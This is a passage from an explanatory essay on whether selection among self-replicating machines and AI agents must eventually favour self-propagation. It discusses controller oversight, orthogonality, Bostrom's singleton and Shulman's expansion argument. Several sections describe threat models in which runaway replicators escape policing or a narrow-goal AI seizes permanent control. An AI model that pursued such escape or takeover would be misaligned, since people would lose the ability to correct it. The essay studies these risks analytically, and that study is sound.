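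Ellen also extrapolates from energy use, which has grown roughly exponentially for about a thousand years. If it kept growing at that pace, in less than 400 years waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead. Growth of 3 per cent a year for 400 years would multiply energy use by about 136,000. But this calculation has nothing to do with selection among machine parts, since it would apply equally to a civilisation without AI. People usually conclude from such figures that the growth will have to stop.

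Selection could act fastest on software, which can copy itself in seconds. Checksums can protect stored software but not code that changes as it learns. Ellen's estimate is therefore more plausible for machinery that constantly redesigns itself than for machinery that keeps to approved designs.

### Could a controller keep up?

Ellen argues that no controller could keep up with selection, because its sensors and calculations cover only a tiny share of the physical effects that selection acts on. But a controller may not need to track them all. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking any air molecules. Similarly, a system that protected people could monitor the air, water, farmland and people's health, then shut down whatever machinery was doing damage, even if it had not predicted the damage. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, although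 industry had used them for decades before anyone discovered the problem.

This approach works only if the controller notices harm before it becomes irreversible and can still stop the machinery causing it. Ellen doubts either would remain possible as the system grew, because its possible effects would multiply faster than the controller's ability to model them. That would be a serious problem if growth were unavoidable, but a controller could also limit the machinery's size and complexity.

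Ellen's second problem is that the controller can make errors too. Correcting them would require another controller, which would need its own controller, and so on without end. This is less troubling, because controllers can check one another. An AI system could also use its growing intelligence to improve its safeguards, so that several independent ones would have to fail together before anything went wrong.

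Another critic cited India's cattle as an example of long-lasting restraint, since people could eat them but the Hindu majority treats them as sacred. Ellen answers that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a very short time in evolutionary terms, and that cattle and people thrive in much the same environment. He adds that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, since a few unrestrained ones could keep growing. This last point is the most important, because it means that voluntary restraint would probably not be enough and the restrained majority would have to police the rest.

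Whether policing must eventually fail depends on how the risk of failure changes over time, even though a runaway replicator may need to escape only once. The table compares three possibilities, each starting with a 1 per cent chance of failure in the first century.

| Chance of failure in later centuries | Chance of failure within 10,000 years | Chance of ever failing |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 100% |
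| Falls to a half of 1%, then a third, a quarter and so on | 5% | 100%, but even odds take about 10<sup>30</sup> centuries |
| Halves every century | 2% | 2% |

In the second case, failure is theoretically certain but does not matter in practice. In the third, control will probably last forever, although some risk always remains. A controller that learned from its mistakes might reduce the risk in roughly this way, but the risk would rise if the machinery became harder to oversee each century.

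### Does selection make intelligence the only lasting goal?

Land argues against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. The standard illustration is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed out that even such an agent would have reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and become more efficient, because these help with nearly any goal. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, calls this point irrefutable and quotes Land's more radical view that these drives are the only real purposes. According to Land, whatever else seems to be an ultimate value is an overgrown version of one of these drives.

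*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) turns Land's view into an argument about competition. It accepts that an intelligent paperclip-maker could exist and that intelligence does not make an agent kind, but argues that a narrow goal would put the agent at a disadvantage. As its understanding of the world deepened, the agent would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip. It would also have to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. Rivals that valued intelligence and freedom of action for their own sake would avoid both problems and eventually win.

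The essay takes human history as weak evidence for this. Evolution gave people urges to explore and to gain status, and with intelligence these urges led to rockets and abstract mathematics. People also invented birth control and founded monasteries. These examples suggest that goals can change greatly as intelligence grows. But they don't suggest that goals change toward self-propagation, since birth control and monasteries reduce how many descendants people have.

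The essay argues that a system which merely filled the universe with repetitions would have stopped improving, and that better systems would overrun it. It therefore does not predict that the winners will value copying. Landry and Ellen, by contrast, expect selection to favour whatever makes more machinery. Both sides consider the outcome inevitable but disagree about what it will be.

Intelligence also uses resources that could go into copying, so selection favours it only when it leads to enough extra copies to make up for them, and often favours replicators that do without it. One reader of the essay gave the example of ants, which thrive because they suit their surroundings. If small agents could copy themselves using few resources and borrow useful parts from competitors, huge numbers of simple ones might beat a few clever ones. The reply was that ants are not competing with people for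 control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That is true of ants, but Tierra's parasites and Spiegelman's RNA both reduced the numbers of longer replicators as they spread.

An agent can also pursue intelligence without making it an ultimate goal. The paperclip-maker could study physics and build better computers for a million years because this would lead to more paperclips. The essay concedes that such an agent would behave much like its rivals, but predicts that its narrow goal would eventually put it at a disadvantage. It doesn't estimate how large that disadvantage would be, so it can't show whether the difference would appear within a century or never.

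The essay lists observations that would count against its argument. Highly capable models might keep exactly the goals they were trained on even when their understanding of the world changed, or self-modifying AI systems might protect arbitrary goals. Researchers can look for both. Land also welcomes a future that belongs to intelligence alone, but whether that future would be good is a separate question from whether selection would produce it.

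A single system with a narrow goal might also win early and prevent anyone from competing with it again. The essay calls this possibility the real crux. It argues that permanent control would be extremely demanding, because the system would have to repair itself, police its own descendants and anticipate threats it could not fully model. This is a good reason to think that the system would need great intelligence, but it does not show that the system would come to value intelligence for its own sake.

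### One authority over everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered using such control to protect human values in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He worried that unrestricted competition might keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while eliminating everything people care about. For example, beings that never rested or played might outcompete those that did, until nobody was left who enjoyed anything.

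Bostrom proposed changing what counts as fitness, which would amount to selective breeding on the scale of a civilisation. If the joyless workers left 10 per cent more successors than other people, a tax that reduced their number of successors by just over 9 per cent would cancel the advantage, and a higher tax would reverse it. But if only one country imposed the tax, the workers could multiply elsewhere and return with greater numbers or wealth. Bostrom therefore argued that in some circumstances only a globally coordinated policy would work.

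He called a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton". That agency might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent AI. It would need to be able to prevent serious challenges to its rules, but it would not have to make every decision. In principle, it could let people live however they liked, provided they did not build or become unrestrained replicators.

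An authority strong enough to stop every unwanted replicator could probably also stop every political opponent. If it made a terrible mistake or fell under a tyrant's control, no outside power could correct it and nobody could escape. Watching for dangerous copying in every laboratory and data centre could require intrusive surveillance. The authority would also have to prevent harmful selection within itself, such as officials or AI systems gaining influence by exaggerating threats.

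Less drastic arrangements might be enough. Several powerful states could jointly enforce a ban on self-sustaining machinery while remaining rivals in other ways. If territory were much easier to defend than to take, those who chose not to expand could also protect themselves. But states can break agreements, and defence protects only what someone already holds, so the fastest replicators could still take everything unclaimed.

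How much risk is worth accepting depends heavily on the timescale. If harmful selection would take 100,000 years, creating a permanent world authority now would be reckless, since later generations would have plenty of time to find a better solution. If it would take decades, waiting could be more dangerous, because replicators that had spread widely might be impossible to remove. An authority limited to self-copying machines would carry fewer risks than one with power over everything, but it would still need a way to inspect those machines.

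### Expanding first and choosing later

Selection for expansion may also leave values unchanged. The researcher Carl Shulman makes this argument with two imaginary civilisations that start to colonise space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts if they wait until there is nothing left to claim before spending resources on happy lives.

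Both civilisations would send out self-replicating probes, each carrying a vast amount of information for navigating and building more probes. Shulman suggests that an instruction to create happy lives later might add only a billionth to that information and slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians' probes would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts', which would matter much less than accidents and the uneven spacing of the stars.

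Postponing other uses of resources until after expansion makes a large difference because growth compounds. Suppose two populations would each double every generation, but one spends 1 per cent of its resources on something else each time. After 100 generations it is 37 per cent as large as the other, and after 1,000 generations only 0.004 per cent as large. It would have kept pace if it had delayed that spending until the expansion was over.

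Every kind of agent would expand at nearly the same rate, so the covariance between values and reproduction in the Price equation would be close to zero. Selection would eliminate agents that were unwilling to expand, but would barely favor one reason for expanding over another. This also undermines Land's argument, since an instruction to make paperclips takes up no more room than an instruction to create happy lives.

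The argument is less comforting than it appears because it applies to bad values as well as good ones. Whatever mixture of values exists when the expansion starts would persist. Patient agents would also behave like pure replicators for as long as the expansion lasted, so any benevolent plans they had for the distant future would do little for people living in the way of their factories.

It also fails under several conditions:

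- **Expansion has no end.** Even a tiny delay eventually matters if there is always more to claim. With a penalty of one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians would fall ten light years behind after 10 trillion light years. Shulman points out that the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so the race would stop long before then.
- **Values change on the way.** A probe whose instructions to stop have been lost could keep expanding, and so could its descendants. Shulman expects error correction to make this very rare.
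- **Agents are impatient.** The economist Robin Hanson agreed that the strategy could work but noted that it needs great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is different from finding a person who has it.
- **Conquered territory is hard to defend.** If attackers can easily take a star system, its owners have to keep spending on weapons and can never safely turn to anything else.
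- **Good values restrict how an agent competes.** An agent that refuses to cause suffering or destroy inhabited worlds may be slower than one that does not care.

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for ways in which good values might have an inherent disadvantage. Even if people learned to make AI systems do what they wanted, Carlsmith argues, values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering might lose to "locust-like" ones that seek growth and power for their own sake. Carlsmith sees a trade-off, because restraining agents with locust-like values would require control that could itself be abused. One respondent was more optimistic, guessing that defence would probably be easier than attack in space and that letting such agents compete freely would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. Nobody has the evidence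 to make such a guess precise, but the outcome depends heavily on whether military technology favours attack or defence.

### What "inevitable" would have to mean

For self-propagation to win whatever people want, four things would have to be true together:

1. **Unlimited time.** Selection must continue for as long as it needs, however small the advantage.
2. **Persistent variation.** New heritable differences must keep arising, and they must affect both what replicators value and how fast they multiply. If patient agents with different values expand equally fast, variation in values is not enough.
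3. **Open competition.** Faster copiers must be able to take resources from slower ones, or to claim new resources that the slower ones need.
4. **No effective correction.** No person, institution or AI system may keep removing harmful variants faster than they spread.

The first condition cannot be literally true in a universe where usable energy runs out, though the time available might still be long enough. The other three depend partly on what people and their machines do, and they affect one another. For instance, competition makes correction harder, because anyone who puts fewer resources into safeguards can put more into growth. Only one of the conditions would have to fail to prevent the outcome, but it would have to keep failing for as long as the others held.
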